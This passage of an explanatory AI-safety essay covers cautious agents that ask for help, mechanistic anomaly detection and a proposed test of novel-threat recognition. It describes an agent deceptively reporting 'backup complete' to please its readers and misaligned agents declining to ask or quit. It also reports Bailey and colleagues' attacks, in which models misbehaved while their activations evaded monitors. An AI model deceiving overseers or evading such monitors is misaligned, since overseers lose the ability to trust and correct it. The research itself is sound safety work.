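for some fixed number L. The two uploads put this assumption under strain. Suppose the descriptions of the two situations are only 0.001 apart. The mentor would upload to the company's account but would refuse to upload to the stranger's. If copying the upload to the stranger's account lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1 to 0.1, L must be at least 900, and the guarantee becomes very weak. A description that includes who owns the account would move the two situations apart, but then someone must already have known that ownership matters.

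The agent doesn't have to know L, but it must measure the distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect OOD detector, which they call a major open problem. The theorem also assumes that a mentor is always available, that the agent observes everything relevant about its situation, and that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

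Even when all this holds, the agent may ask very often. The bound on the number of requests in T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would give:

| Dimensions | Share of steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

These are upper bounds, and Plaut and colleagues expect an initial set of examples to reduce them. The result shows that safe learning is possible in principle when errors are irreversible, but it assumes that a working detector is available.

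Plaut and other collaborators also tried a simpler form of caution with agents based on language models, which had no expert to ask. They added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent that it could quit, and should if it could not rule out harmful consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, this raised the average safety rating by 0.4 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

An agent with bad aims could refuse to ask for help or to quit. Plaut accepts this. His approach is meant to train agents to be cautious, and other methods are needed to catch agents that are already misaligned.

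### Checking whether an output arose for the usual reason

Such an agent might also produce exactly the outputs its overseers want to see. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed at the Alignment Research Center in 2022, aims to detect this. It tests whether the model produced an output for the same reasons as in trusted cases, rather than whether the input or output is unusual.

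In Christiano's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that has a camera. Normally the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the camera image would look the same. If the AI's internal model of the vault represents what is really happening, the AI has a different reason in each case for predicting that the camera will show a diamond.

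We can reduce this to two internal signals. Let a be 1 if the AI represents the diamond as present, and let b be 1 if it represents a picture in front of the lens. It predicts that the camera will show a diamond if either is 1:

z = max(a, b)

In all trusted cases, b is 0, so "z is 1 because a is 1" explains every prediction of a diamond. For a new case, the detector sets b to its usual value of 0 and checks whether the explanation gives the same prediction.

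| Case | a | b | Prediction z | z according to the usual explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| New lighting in the vault | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| Picture in front of the lens | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Flag |

An ordinary OOD detector might flag the new lighting, because it changes many pixels and activations, but pass the picture. The mechanistic detector passes the lighting and flags the picture. For the two uploads, its task would be to determine whether an agent reports "backup complete" because the company's data are safe or because the agent expects the report to satisfy whoever reads it.

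The results so far come from simplified tests. In 2023, Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether something happened. All the measurements can be positive either because it did happen or because someone tampered with them. Their methods for telling these cases apart beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

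Nobody has a full explanation of a large language model's behaviour, so these methods use substitutes such as distances between activations. Researchers must then decide, again, which differences matter. They also have to choose how detailed an explanation should be. For example, the explanation "The report says the backup is complete because the checks passed" is too coarse, because it also covers cases where the checks were faked. If an explanation instead lists every activation, no new case will match it.

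Attackers can also evade detection deliberately. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues made language models misbehave while the models' activations looked normal to several kinds of monitor, including OOD detectors. Their attacks often cut the recall of probes for harmful behaviour from 100% to 0% while still getting past the model's safeguards 90% of the time. On a harder task, writing database queries, disguising the activations made the model perform worse.

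The method also assumes that the trusted cases are free of tampering and that the model represents the relevant difference. If the trusted data already included faked backups, the method would treat faking as normal. If the model doesn't represent who owns an account, just as the CoinRun agent seems not to represent the coin, it produces both uploads in the same way, and the method has no unusual mechanism to flag.

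### A threat without a category

Safety training and guard models rely on categories of harm that people have already described, and a new danger may not fit any of them. *Can large language models identify novel threats part 1*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes testing whether a language model would refuse to help someone create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in all known life. Scientists warned in 2024 against further work towards mirror life, but according to the post, it is not officially classified as a weapon of mass destruction.

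The post lists six ways a model might recognise such a request as dangerous. It might react to alarming words, match the request to a known category such as biological weapons, or reason that helping could lead to harm. It might also distinguish general knowledge from practical instructions, or become more cautious when the user seems to be an expert trying to improve a design. Finally, it might work out that a harmless-looking technical question is a necessary step in a dangerous project. This last case is another harmful plan made of familiar steps, and recognising it requires considerable knowledge of the subject.

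The post proposes a test but reports no results. Several models would be asked, in structured conversations, how they reason about safety when faced with an unclassified threat, and the answers of more and less capable models would be compared. A model's description of its own reasoning may not match what it does, so comparing refusals would be more informative. Researchers could ask the same model equally detailed questions about mirror life and about officially listed threats, along with harmless questions of similar difficulty.

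In an earlier test, published in 2025, the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked trained biologists to predict the consequences of releasing mirror bacteria. Ten who had help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly in accuracy from two who used only web search. When Esvelt guided the models, Sonnet reasoned correctly and scored 80, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 5. The LessWrong post mentions that some models failed despite expert guidance, but not that Sonnet succeeded. Both models date from 2024 and the groups were tiny, so the results are no guide to current systems. They do suggest that a model can have the knowledge to recognise a threat and still not apply it until someone who already suspects the danger asks the right question.

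An OOD detector would not necessarily flag a question about mirror life. The pretraining data of models trained after 2024 probably includes the published warnings, so the topic may be familiar from pretraining but absent from safety training. A detector that used safety-training data as its reference might flag the question, but it might equally flag one about an obscure and harmless branch of chemistry.
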